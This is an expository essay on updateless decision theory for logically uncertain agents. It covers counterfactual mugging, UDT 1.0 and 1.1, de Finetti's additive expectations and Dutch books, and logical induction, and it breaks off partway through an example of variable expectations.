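# Additive Expectations and Updateless Decisions for Logically Uncertain Agents

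## Updateless decisions and reasoning with limited computation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In the textbook procedure, the agent starts from its prior, meaning the beliefs it held before it made any observation, and updates that prior on what it has since seen. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their updated probabilities. Updateless decision theory, or UDT, drops the update. An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, but it evaluates each possible response using its prior beliefs, and so does roughly what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

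Updateless decision theory grew out of discussions on the online forum LessWrong from 2009 onwards, which mostly assumed an agent with a good prior and as much computing power as it needed. No one could build such an agent. A real agent always has unfinished calculations, including the one that produces its own decision, and nobody yet knows how it should make updateless choices. A 2025 proposal is that its expectations must at least be additive, meaning that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

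### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the case that still motivates the theory. It involves Omega, a stock character in this literature who never lies and predicts other agents perfectly. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version with small sums. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this and must decide whether to pay after the coin has come up heads.

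On the prior, where heads and tails each have probability ½, the two possible policies are worth:

- Pay when asked: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45
- Refuse when asked: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

An updateless agent pays the $10, but an agent that updates on heads refuses. After the update, tails has probability zero, so the $100 drops out of the sum and the agent compares losing $10 with losing nothing. The two standard theories, causal decision theory (which ranks actions by what they bring about) and evidential decision theory (which ranks them by what they are evidence for), therefore both lead to refusal.

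Nesov's own stakes were $100 against $10,000, which gives paying an expected advantage of $4,950. An agent that heard of the game beforehand could bind itself to pay by signing a contract with a third party. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so it can get the larger sum only by being an agent that pays.

Many of Nesov's readers thought it absurd to pay, since the coin has landed, the game will not recur and the money is lost. Others answered that half the time Omega will instead say it would have paid out if the agent were the sort that pays, so one should want to be that sort now. This is correct, but nobody disputes that paying looks better before the toss. The disagreement is over whether the agent should still decide from that earlier point of view after the coin has landed, and UDT holds that it should.

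If it does, the decision depends heavily on the prior. Commenters under Nesov's post imagined a rival, Nomega, who asks for nothing and rewards exactly the agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose Nomega's reward is also $100, and the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting Nomega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying is then worth $45 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $100 × p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An updateless agent with a foolish prior will make foolish decisions, and later observations will not correct them in the usual way.

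### Policies, policy-points and two versions of UDT

To state the rule exactly, let o be an observation, meaning all the information the agent has when it chooses, including its memories. Each observation has a set of available actions, and a policy π maps each observation to one of them. A policy-point is a single observation paired with the action the policy assigns to it. In the mugging, the agent has a real choice at only one observation, "heads, and Omega is asking", so it compares two policies that differ in one policy-point.

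The symbol π∗ is the agent's own name for its actual policy, so "π∗(o) = a" means "on seeing o, I do a". An agent that has not yet worked out what it will do does not know whether this statement is true, but it can ask what it would expect if the statement were true.

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the rule that people now call UDT 1.0. In the notation of Demski and colleagues it reads:

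π∗(o) = the available action a that maximises E(u | π∗(o) = a)

Here u is the agent's utility, E is the expectation under the prior, and the bar means "given that". The observation o appears only as part of a statement about the policy. "Updateless" means only that the agent never conditions on having seen o. The definition has π∗ on both sides, which looks circular, but a program can avoid the circularity by using a standard trick called quining to refer to its own source code.

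Dai thought of the agent as a program S that takes an input and returns an output, and of the world as a program containing S. He wrote the mugging as a few lines of code. If the coin is heads, the world-program runs S on the input "heads" and deducts money if the output is "pay". If the coin is tails, it runs Omega's prediction of S on the same input, "heads", and adds money if the prediction is "pay". The agent's output for "heads" therefore matters in both branches, and the agent has no reason to set the probability of tails to zero. Even if Omega is imperfect, paying has the higher expected value as long as the output "pay" makes the prediction "pay" sufficiently more likely. With a $10 payment and a $100 reward, the required margin is ten percentage points, since paying costs $5 in expectation under the prior and each extra percentage point adds 50 cents.

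An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored on accuracy. The best policy under the prior is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is ½ at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updates after each draw would state the same probabilities.

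Six months later Dai found a fault in his rule and repaired it in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010). The repaired version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π∗ = the policy π that maximises E(u | π∗ = π)

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out the procedure formally. The agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without relying on any input. It keeps the best mapping and uses it to look up the output when an input arrives.

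Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with two buttons, one red and one green. The agent presses one. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the press but not of the rules, tells it that this is the second time, and has it press again. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing.

Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent at the second press assigns probability q to its other instance pressing red. Green is then worth $10 × (1 − q) and red $5 × q, so red is worth more when q exceeds 2/3. At q = 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent that expects itself to press red both times will do so, collecting $5 and confirming its expectation. A UDT 1.1 agent avoids this by comparing all four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and choosing the one worth $10.

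The research post *UDT1.01*, from March 2024, describes the problem in terms of game theory. The agent's instances are like players who all want the same thing, but "everyone presses red" is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player gains by changing its move alone. Because a UDT 1.0 agent changes one move at a time, it can get stuck in this equilibrium.

The 2/3 threshold takes for granted that q stays the same whichever button the agent considers pressing now. Dai had originally expected it not to. Both presses come from one program, so supposing "I press green now" might be strong evidence for "I press green the other time too", and an agent that was certain the two presses matched would compare $10 with $5 and press green. He had assumed that correlations of this kind would always make the best single action agree with the best overall policy, and the 2010 post gave an apparent counterexample.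 Much therefore depends on what an agent believes about the links between its own choices. (If the experimenter does not reveal that this is the second time, the two presses fall under one observation and form one policy-point, and UDT 1.0 picks green every time.)

### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of pi would sensibly bet at even odds on whether it is odd or even, although the definition of pi already determines the digit. Demski and colleagues prefer the name "computational uncertainty".

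Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about logical facts. Its rules give probability 1 to whatever follows from statements that have probability 1, so an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every digit of pi. Commenters under the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argued over how much this matters. One pointed out that if a safe holds some ordinary fact, and its combination is the answer to a hard sum, then not knowing the contents feels the same as not knowing the sum. That is a fair reason to want probabilities for both, but it does not show what rules such probabilities should obey.

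The post applies UDT to this kind of ignorance with an example in which Omega uses the parity of the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. An AI that cannot compute the digit writes a successor program that can, and must decide only whether the successor should pay when it faces the mugging. Having it pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which is worth $4,950 at even odds. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi will therefore write a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. To do without such advance commitments, updateless agents must behave like that successor and keep giving weight to a world they can prove is impossible.

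One commenter thought the argument extended UDT too far. In the original mugging, the agent learns from the coin where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas it learns from a calculation what the collection contains. The commenter tentatively concluded that the agent should refuse. Another commenter doubted that the game is well defined, because if the digit is odd, there may be no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that it is even.

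Logical uncertainty matters to UDT even when Omega uses a real coin, because of the agent's view of itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, considered a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. It will take exactly one action. A sufficiently accurate description of the world gives every other action probability zero, and an expectation conditional on an event A is the ratio

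E(u | A) = E(u × 1_A) / P(A)

where 1_A equals 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. For an action the agent will not take, this is zero divided by zero. An agent that could see every consequence of its own source code would know that it pays, and E(u | π∗(o) = refuse) would have no value to compare with anything.

The agent's response to the input "heads" is the output of a particular program, so it is the same kind of fact as a digit of pi. An agent that has not finished deciding is uncertain about both for the same reason. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory to repair the ratio by making the agent uncertain about what it will do. Logical uncertainty looks less contrived, since a bounded agent has it anyway. It makes the denominator positive, so the ratio is defined, but the ratio may still be a poor guide to action.

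In 2009, Dai wrote that an agent is not "logically omniscient" and so cannot be certain what its choice entails. He gave his decision program a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the missing beliefs, but left how it should work as an open problem.

### The version a bounded agent could use

UDT 1.1 gives better answers than UDT 1.0, but no agent could run it in any but very small worlds. Suppose that on each of n steps the agent sees one of two signals and has two actions to choose from. A policy must name an action for every possible history of signals before the last step. With three steps there are 7 such histories and 2⁷ = 128 policies. With five steps there are 31 histories and about two billion policies, and with ten steps there are nearly 10³⁰⁸ policies. *UDT1.01* describes the naive method's running time as double-exponential in the number of steps. It also gives a reason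 to think that no shortcut works in general, because for any policy one can describe an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every deviation from it. An agent can avoid the full search only if it knows that its environment is not of this kind.

Demski and colleagues also object to UDT 1.1 because capable agents do new thinking when they meet a new situation. An agent that settled every response in one enormous calculation at the start would have no thinking left to do, and its prior, the beliefs it held when it had thought least, would have to be good enough to guide every response. The sentence "π∗ = π" is also awkward to hold beliefs about, because it specifies the agent's response to every possible observation. If there are infinitely many possible observations, it can't be written out as a table.

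UDT 1.0 requires much less of the agent. At observation o, the agent compares the actions available at o, and each comparison involves a short statement about a single policy-point. It does not need to know what it will do at other observations. But as the red button example shows, a UDT 1.0 agent does well only where its beliefs about its other choices do not trap it, and the existing results on whether such an agent would want to rewrite its own decision procedure assume there are no such traps. Demski and colleagues still set out to adapt this version. To do so, they need a way for a logically uncertain agent to assign a sensible value to E(u | π∗(o) = a).

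In March 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjectured that UDT 1.0 can be adapted to logically uncertain agents whose expectations are additive, meaning that the expectations of A and B sum to the expectation of A + B, and whose beliefs meet some further constraints. They gave no proof and described the ideas behind the conjecture as preliminary.

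## What additive expectations require, and what they cost

The additivity in this conjecture is a rule from a theory of betting that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed from the 1930s onwards. He defined an agent's expectation of an uncertain quantity as the price at which the agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a contract paying that quantity. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and an agent would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 45 cents. The agent then has an expectation of 0.45 for the quantity that is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise.

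If an agent's betting prices are inconsistent, an opponent can place bets that are certain to take money from it. De Finetti used this to argue for the ordinary laws of probability. The argument is weaker for an agent that has not worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, and the full set of laws would leave such an agent with no logical uncertainty. A limited form of additivity avoids this problem, but it requires much less of the agent than the ordinary laws.

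### Expectations as prices

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, set out de Finetti's argument as a game. The agent announces a price E(X) for every quantity X on a list. An opponent then decides how many units of each contract to sell to the agent, where a negative number means that the opponent buys, and the agent has to accept. If the opponent chooses α units of X, the agent gains

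α × (X − E(X))

and its gains on all the contracts add up. The prices are coherent if no finite set of trades guarantees the agent a loss. A set of trades that does guarantee a loss is known as a Dutch book.

An agent can avoid Dutch books only if its prices meet four conditions:

- Additivity: E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y)
- Scaling: E(cX) = c × E(X) for any fixed number c
- Non-negativity: if X cannot be below 0, then E(X) is not below 0
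- Value 1 for the constant 1: E(1) = 1

An agent that broke the last condition by pricing a guaranteed dollar at 90 cents would have to sell dollars for 90 cents each. Additivity applies even when X and Y are dependent, such as when Y is always 1 − X.

Probabilities are then a special case of expectations. For a sentence S, let 1_S be the variable that equals 1 if S is true and 0 if it is false, and define P(S) as E(1_S). If S and T cannot both be true, the variable for "S or T" equals 1_S + 1_T, so additivity gives the usual rule that the probabilities of exclusive possibilities add. If a quantity X has finitely many possible values x₁, …, x_k, it equals the sum of each value multiplied by the 0/1 variable for "X has that value". Its expectation is therefore the usual probability-weighted average, x₁ × P(X = x₁) + … + x_k × P(X = x_k).

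De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they are all expectations under a single probability distribution. The distribution needs to be additive only over finite lists of mutually exclusive possibilities.

### Conditional expectations

An agent choosing between actions needs conditional expectations, which it can also treat as prices. Suppose the agent agrees to buy u at price c, on the understanding that both sides cancel the trade if A turns out to be false. Its gain is 1_A × (u − c). The price is fair if this gain has expectation 0, which by additivity and scaling means that

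E(u × 1_A) − c × P(A) = 0

If P(A) is above zero, the only solution is c = E(u × 1_A) / P(A), the ratio given earlier for E(u | A). If P(A) is zero and u is bounded, every c satisfies the equation, which is why the ratio fails for an action the agent is certain not to take.

Seidenfeld and colleagues warn against confusing these called-off prices with a rule for learning. The agent sets the price now, for a bet that may later be cancelled. Even if these prices are coherent, they don't determine what price the agent should set after learning that A is true. A UDT 1.0 agent needs only the called-off price, because it evaluates E(u | π∗(o) = a) for each action before it knows which one it will take.

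The law of total expectation follows in a similar way. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be possibilities of which exactly one holds. Their 0/1 variables add up to 1, so u is the sum of the products u × 1_Aᵢ, and additivity gives

E(u) = P(A₁) × E(u | A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) × E(u | Aₙ)

In counterfactual mugging, paying is worth $45, with heads contributing −$5 and tails $50. Additivity constrains only the total, so an agent that estimated the contributions at −$20 and $65 would also reach $45, despite being badly wrong about both branches.

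### A certain loss

Suppose an agent prices A at 0.4, B at 0.3 and A + B at 0.8. The opponent sells it A + B for 0.8 and buys A and B from it for a total of 0.7. When the contracts fall due, the agent collects A + B and hands over A and B. These payments cancel whatever the two quantities turn out to be, so the agent has lost 0.1. If the agent had instead priced A + B at 0.6, the opponent would have made the same trades in reverse and again taken 0.1. The loss per unit traded is the gap between the price of A + B and the sum of the prices of A and B.

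People do not always want their prices for money to be additive. A cautious person might pay only $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and $40 for the matching ticket on tails, but $100 for both, since together they guarantee $100. *An Essential Analogy Between Coherent Previsions of Random Gains and Well-Behaved Preferences* points out that a decision-maker whose prices for money are additive is risk-neutral. This matters little for UDT, because u is measured in utility, which already accounts for any dislike of risky money.

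### Why coherent beliefs about sentences are not enough

Additivity for sums may look redundant if the agent's probabilities for sentences already obey the laws of probability. Whether it is depends on how much logic those laws cover. Demski and colleagues start from an agent whose beliefs are propositionally coherent, meaning that they satisfy two rules:

- Every propositional tautology, such as "φ or not φ", has probability 1.
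- If φ and ψ contradict each other by propositional logic alone, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities.

Propositional logic covers only the way "and", "or" and "not" combine sentences. It does not cover what the sentences say about numbers.

Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and let C = (A + B)/2. Suppose an agent prices "A = 1" and "B = 1" at 0.9 each, and "C > 0" and "C > 1/2" at 0.1 each. These prices break neither rule. The four sentences are unrelated in propositional logic, so treating them as independent events with these probabilities is propositionally coherent.

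C can be 0, 1/2 or 1, so it equals half the 0/1 variable for "C > 0" plus half the 0/1 variable for "C > 1/2". Its expectation is 0.1 when calculated from the prices of bets on those two variables, but 0.9 when calculated from the prices of bets on A and B. The opponent buys half a unit of each bet on C for a total of 0.1, sells half a unit of each bet on A and B for a total of 0.9, and keeps 0.8 for certain.

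The agent could have avoided this loss if it had been certain that "C > 0" holds exactly when A or B is 1, and that "C > 1/2" holds exactly when both are. Propositional coherence would then have forced the prices of "C > 0" and "C > 1/2" to add up to 1.8, giving C an expectation of 0.9. Additivity therefore helps when the agent is not yet certain of such arithmetic facts. There are infinitely many of them, so a bounded agent will always be uncertain of some. Demski and colleagues propose real-value coherence as a separate constraint partly for this reason, and additivity is the only example they give of what it includes.

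### Why full coherence is too much

Requiring instead that the agent give equal expectations to any two provably equal quantities would eliminate logical uncertainty. Let T be any theorem. The variable 1_T is provably equal to the constant 1, so its expectation, and therefore the probability of T, must be 1.

Seidenfeld and colleagues note, for example, that because the sixth decimal digit of π is 2 in every possible world, any other price for it is incoherent. This rules out 4.5, the average of the ten digits, which would be a reasonable price before calculating. They take the problem from Leonard Savage, who helped found Bayesian decision theory. He observed in 1967 that a person who had to bet money on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if that cost more than the prize.

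Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, apply the same reasoning to programs. If a program outputs x, then "this program outputs x" is a theorem, since a record of the program's steps proves it. A coherent agent must therefore be certain of the output of every program that halts. They also note that no program can compute fully coherent probabilities, because it would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is provably impossible.

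Non-negativity can cause the same trouble even if the agent drops the rule about provably equal quantities. Suppose the agent keeps additivity and gives a non-negative expectation to every provably non-negative quantity. The quantity 1_T − 1 is provably 0, so its expectation is at least 0. By additivity, E(1_T) − 1 is also at least 0, so T again has probability 1.

### Sums written as sums

An agent can remain uncertain about logic if additivity applies only to sums that are written as sums. When it joins the names of two variables with a plus sign to form "A + B", it must assign that expression the expectation E(A) + E(B). It may assign a different expectation to another expression that only a long proof shows to be equal. The non-negativity requirement must then also be limited to expressions whose form makes clear that they are non-negative, such as sums of 0/1 variables.

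With these limits, the agent can choose any expectations between 0 and 1 for its basic 0/1 variables and extend them to all written sums without contradiction. For example, it can give "1 if the sixth digit of π is 2" an expectation of 0.1 and still be additive. Some equalities hold automatically. "A + B" and "B + A" get the same expectation, because each is the sum of the expectations of A and B.

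The limits also make the requirement much weaker. In the example with C, an agent must price the written expression "(A + B)/2" at 0.9. But its prices for "C > 0" and "C > 1/2" can still imply 0.1 for C, because no written sum connects those sentences to A and B. To prevent this, the agent must also price C as the sum of its two threshold variables and treat that sum as equal to the expression containing A and B. To be useful, real-value coherence would have to cover some such equalities, but not so many that every theorem becomes certain.

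Requiring equal prices only where the equality is easy to see fails as a compromise. Elga and Rayo (2021) show why in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, using the requirement that a sentence never be more probable than something it obviously entails. Many proofs reach a surprising conclusion through a series of obvious steps. If the agent's probability may not fall at any single step, it cannot fall from the first step to the last, so the agent has to respect the surprising entailment too. Similarly, if expectations must give matching prices across each easy equality, they must do so across any chain of them.

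Elga and Rayo also argue against giving up on such rules altogether. In their example, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, and the answer is on a note nearby. Watson should look at the note, but a theory that makes him certain of every logical truth gives him no reason to. Even so, it would be irrational for him to think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny".

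One proposal is to give the agent several sets of beliefs, each coherent on its own and used in different circumstances. For example, someone may know how to spell "dreamt" and still fail to think of it when a crossword asks for a word ending in "mt". This model allows for competent reasoners who are not omniscient, but an updateless agent built this way would need some rule for deciding which set to use as its prior.

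Garrabrant and colleagues instead require additivity only in the limit. Their condition applies to any three lists of sentences that a program can write out quickly, where exactly one of the three sentences in each position is provably true. As the agent works through later positions, thinking for longer each time, the probabilities it assigns to the three sentences must approach a total of 1. From this and two simpler conditions, they prove that pairs of provably equivalent sentences on such lists come to have nearly equal probabilities, even when the proofs of equivalence are far too long to find. The agent need not be certain of any particular theorem at any particular time. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, so a decision made today could still rely on probabilities that are far from additive.

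### The cost of checking coherence

Checking coherence also takes a lot of computation. Lad, Dickey and Rahman explain in *The fundamental theorem of prevision* that, in the finite case, de Finetti's theory becomes a problem in linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Each possible world has an unknown probability. These probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and each price the agent has announced adds an equation. The prices are coherent if some set of probabilities satisfies all these constraints. The same calculation finds the range of coherent prices for a new quantity. For example, if "A" and "B" each have probability 0.9, "A and B" must have a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Lad and colleagues extend the method to agents that state only bounds or orderings for some of their prices.

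The difficulty lies in the number of worlds. A hundred unrelated yes-or-no sentences allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Cleverer methods avoid listing them all, but probably none is fast in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem with that property. Computer scientists know the problem as probabilistic satisfiability, and a short argument shows why it is NP-complete:

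- It is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability. Take any formula of propositional logic and price it at 1. The price is coherent exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true, and finding out whether one exists is already NP-complete.
- A proposed solution is quick to check. If m prices are coherent, a standard fact about linear equations guarantees a distribution that produces them using at most m + 1 worlds, and a computer can verify such a short list quickly.

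This difficulty already arises for propositional coherence. Full coherence is harder still, because pricing a sentence at 1 is coherent only if the axioms do not refute the sentence, and no program can decide that in every case. Additivity for written sums takes much less computation. It needs one unknown for each basic variable instead of one for each possible world, and linear programs of that size can be solved quickly. The computationally hard part of coherence is therefore enforcing the logical relations between sentences, which an agent can skip and still price written sums additively.

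Researchers have looked for ways to keep part of that logic with limited computation. *New report*, a 2014 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Paul Christiano's attempt to give a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic. He identified the central difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner while keeping the reasoner's ability to draw useful inferences and learn from evidence.

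### Opponents who know more logic

Even when an agent could be coherent, a Dutch book does not always show that it is irrational. Demski and colleagues point out that the argument tacitly assumes a bookie who knows exactly as much as the agent. A bookie who knows more can win money even from a rational agent.

With ordinary facts, it is easy to tell a Dutch book, which wins in every possible world, from a bet that wins through superior knowledge. An opponent that has looked inside a box can bet on its contents and win, but the same bet would have lost if the contents had been different. The sixth decimal digit of π, however, is 2 in every possible world, so an opponent that has merely calculated it can place a bet that counts as a Dutch book, even though it only used information the agent lacked.

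I find it hard to see how this kind of loss could show that the agent reasoned badly.

This kind of loss differs from the one caused by prices of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. An opponent can exploit those prices without doing any calculation that the agent has not done. It only needs to know that a contract on A + B pays what the contracts on A and B pay together, and an agent that understands the plus sign knows this too. The Dutch book argument therefore supports additivity for written sums even when the agent's logic is limited, but it does not support requiring equal prices for all quantities that are provably equal. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, which requires only that an agent's prices not be easy to exploit.

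Seidenfeld and colleagues are less satisfied with limited rules. They note that de Finetti, in 1974, required an agent that prices some variables to price their sums and multiples, but not every event definable from them with "and", "or" and "not". Others weakened the rules differently, for instance by keeping only propositional logic. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that people's real uncertainty about mathematics need not follow any of these boundaries, and that the proposals lack a theory of how such an agent should decide. UDT would supply a decision rule, but the first objection would still apply to it.

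They prefer to keep the full standard and measure how far an agent falls short of it, by dividing the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. In one version, the incoherence of a single price for a mathematical constant is the distance between the price and the constant. The sixth digit of π after the decimal point is 2, so a price of 4.5 for it scores 2.5 and a price of 2.1 scores 0.1.

On this approach, an incoherent agent still has reason to calculate conditional expectations in the usual way. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the agent prices them at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8 instead of 1. It then has to price a bet on the third event against the first, called off if the second happens. The usual ratio gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. By the theorem behind this approach, any price from 0.375 to 0.625 avoids increasing the agent's rate of guaranteed loss, and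 the ratio is always in the permitted range.

A logically uncertain agent can also learn by computing. For example, a random point in a circle lands inside an inscribed square with probability 2/π. An agent that spreads its belief evenly over all possible values of this probability is incoherent, because the probability is a constant. But if the agent draws random points, records how many land in the square and applies Bayes' rule, its beliefs converge on 2/π and its measured incoherence shrinks to zero.

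### Separate prices for buying and selling

The Dutch book argument for additivity also assumes that someone eventually settles every bet. Bets on mathematics may pay out only when a proof appears, and for some sentences no proof exists either way. Let S and T be exclusive, and suppose the agent prices "S or T" above the sum of its prices for S and T. The opponent would like to sell "S or T" and buy the other two. But a proof of "S or T" might appear without any proof of which one is true, and the opponent would then pay out and collect nothing. If "S or T" is priced below the sum, the opposite trades remain safe. The argument therefore establishes only that

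P(S) + P(T) ≤ P(S or T)

Some writers on logical uncertainty call this sub-additivity, although mathematicians usually call an inequality in this direction superadditivity. The objection is weaker for bets on the outputs of programs that halt, since running the program would eventually settle the bet.

The same inequality appears in theories that let an agent buy at one price and sell at another. Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2020), in *Computable randomness is about more than probabilities*, define a lower expectation, which can be read as the highest price the agent would pay for a bet. It must be at least the lowest possible payoff and scale with the size of the bet, and the lower expectations of two bets must add up to no more than the lower expectation of the combined bet. An agent that knows nothing about a coin might pay nothing for a bet that pays $1 on heads and nothing for one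 that pays $1 on tails, but would pay $1 for both together.

A lower expectation of this kind is always the minimum over some set of ordinary probability distributions. In one example with three outcomes, each of three distributions gives a different outcome probability 0 and the other two probability 1/2 each. A bet that pays 1, −2 and 3 on the three outcomes has expectations of 1/2, 2 and −1/2 under these distributions, so its lower expectation is −1/2. Its upper expectation, the lowest price at which the agent would sell, is 2. The agent declines to trade at prices between these two.

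Using a set of distributions lets a cautious agent avoid inventing an exact number, but it does not by itself allow for logical uncertainty. If every distribution in the set is fully coherent, each assigns every theorem probability 1, so the minimum is also 1. The set would have to include distributions that break some logical laws, which brings back the question of which laws to keep.

Lower expectations also make decisions harder. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the agent can say only that the probability of tails is between 0.05 and 0.5. Refusing is worth $0, but the expected value of paying ranges from −$4.50 to $45. The agent refuses if it maximises its lower expectation and pays if it maximises its upper expectation. UDT 1.0 therefore needs either a single number for each action or a further rule for comparing ranges. Additive expectations supply the single number, even when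 the agent has little basis for choosing it.

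## How a logical inductor estimates random variables

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the bookie of the Dutch book argument with programs of limited speed that trade against the agent's prices day after day. These programs may win some money, but the agent fails only if one of them can win without limit while risking a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that passes. It also proves that the expectations of any agent that passes become additive in the long run.

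### Prices, proofs and traders

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices for sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Its price for a sentence S on day n, Pₙ(S), lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of S on that day. One share of S is worth $1 if S is true and nothing if S is false, and traders can buy or sell any number of shares at the day's price.

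The inductor also gradually receives proven facts from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never removes one. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The inductor's prices are meant to become sensible before the proofs arrive, because an inductor that only copied the list would give no useful estimate for a long computation until the computation had finished.

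A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. A strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Judging whether a trader is winning requires valuing its shares in sentences that nobody has settled. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares using worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. In each plausible world, the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value. The trader exploits the market if these totals, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some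 fixed level but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Until the sentence is proved, it is false in some plausible worlds, where the trader has lost 50 cents on each share. After the proof, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains another 50 cents a day forever. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit.

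Valuing shares this way also handles bets that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "S or T" but prove neither S nor T. A trader buys ten shares of S at 20 cents each and ten shares of T at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "S or T" is on the list, at least one of S and T is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead even though no proof will ever settle either bet. The argument for additivity therefore works in both directions, so if S and T are exclusive, the price of "S or T" cannot stay above or below the sum of their prices.

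A trader can still make some profit from logical facts that the inductor's prices don't yet reflect. For example, a trader with the sixth digit of π built into it can buy shares in the right answer while they are cheap. But its total profit must stay within some limit, so the price has to rise towards $1. The inductor can therefore satisfy the criterion without pricing every digit correctly from the start.

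### How the algorithm finds prices

The prices depend on what the traders will do, and the traders respond to the prices. This could be a problem for a self-referential sentence such as S, "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought S at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring strategies to be continuous, so that a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the trade. A continuous strategy that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do nothing at some price in between. For a sequence of sentences like S, one for each day, they prove that a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents.

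The algorithm first sets prices against a single trader. Any set of prices for the sentences the trader deals in can be adjusted by adding to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (or subtracting the number it would sell) and cutting the results off at 0 and 1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing, so neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds a set close enough to the fixed point that the trades on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The trader's gains over all days then add up to less than $1.

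The last step combines all the efficiently computable traders into one. The algorithm goes through a list of all these traders, adding one each day. For every whole number b, it makes a copy of each trader with the trades scaled down so that the copy can never lose more than b dollars. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the combined trader makes the weighted sum of all the copies' trades. These weights limit the copies' total losses to $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and that copy's unlimited gains would outweigh the $2. The combined trader would then exploit the market, which is impossible because its gains stay below $1.

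A small case shows how the weights affect a price. Suppose only two traders deal in S. At price p, the first wants to buy 0.6 − p shares and has weight 1/2, while the second wants to buy 0.9 − p shares and has weight 1/4. The combined trade is

½ × (0.6 − p) + ¼ × (0.9 − p)

which is zero at p = 0.7. The price is an average of the two traders' opinions, with twice as much weight on the first. If the first trader's opinions are often wrong, it will use up its budgets and have less influence on later prices.

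### Variables and their expectations

So far the inductor has prices only for sentences. To extend it to quantities, Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula with one free variable that provably defines exactly one number. For example, "x² = 9 and x > 0" defines the number 3. A formula can also define the output of a program on a given input. The formula only has to describe the program, so it can be short even if the program would take centuries to run.

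For simplicity, they consider variables with values between 0 and 1, so a bounded utility has to be rescaled to fit. The expectation of X, with precision k, is the average price of k threshold sentences:

E(X) = (1/k) × [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/k") + … + P("X > (k − 1)/k")]

With k = 4, suppose the prices are:

- "X > 0": 0.95
- "X > 1/4": 0.80
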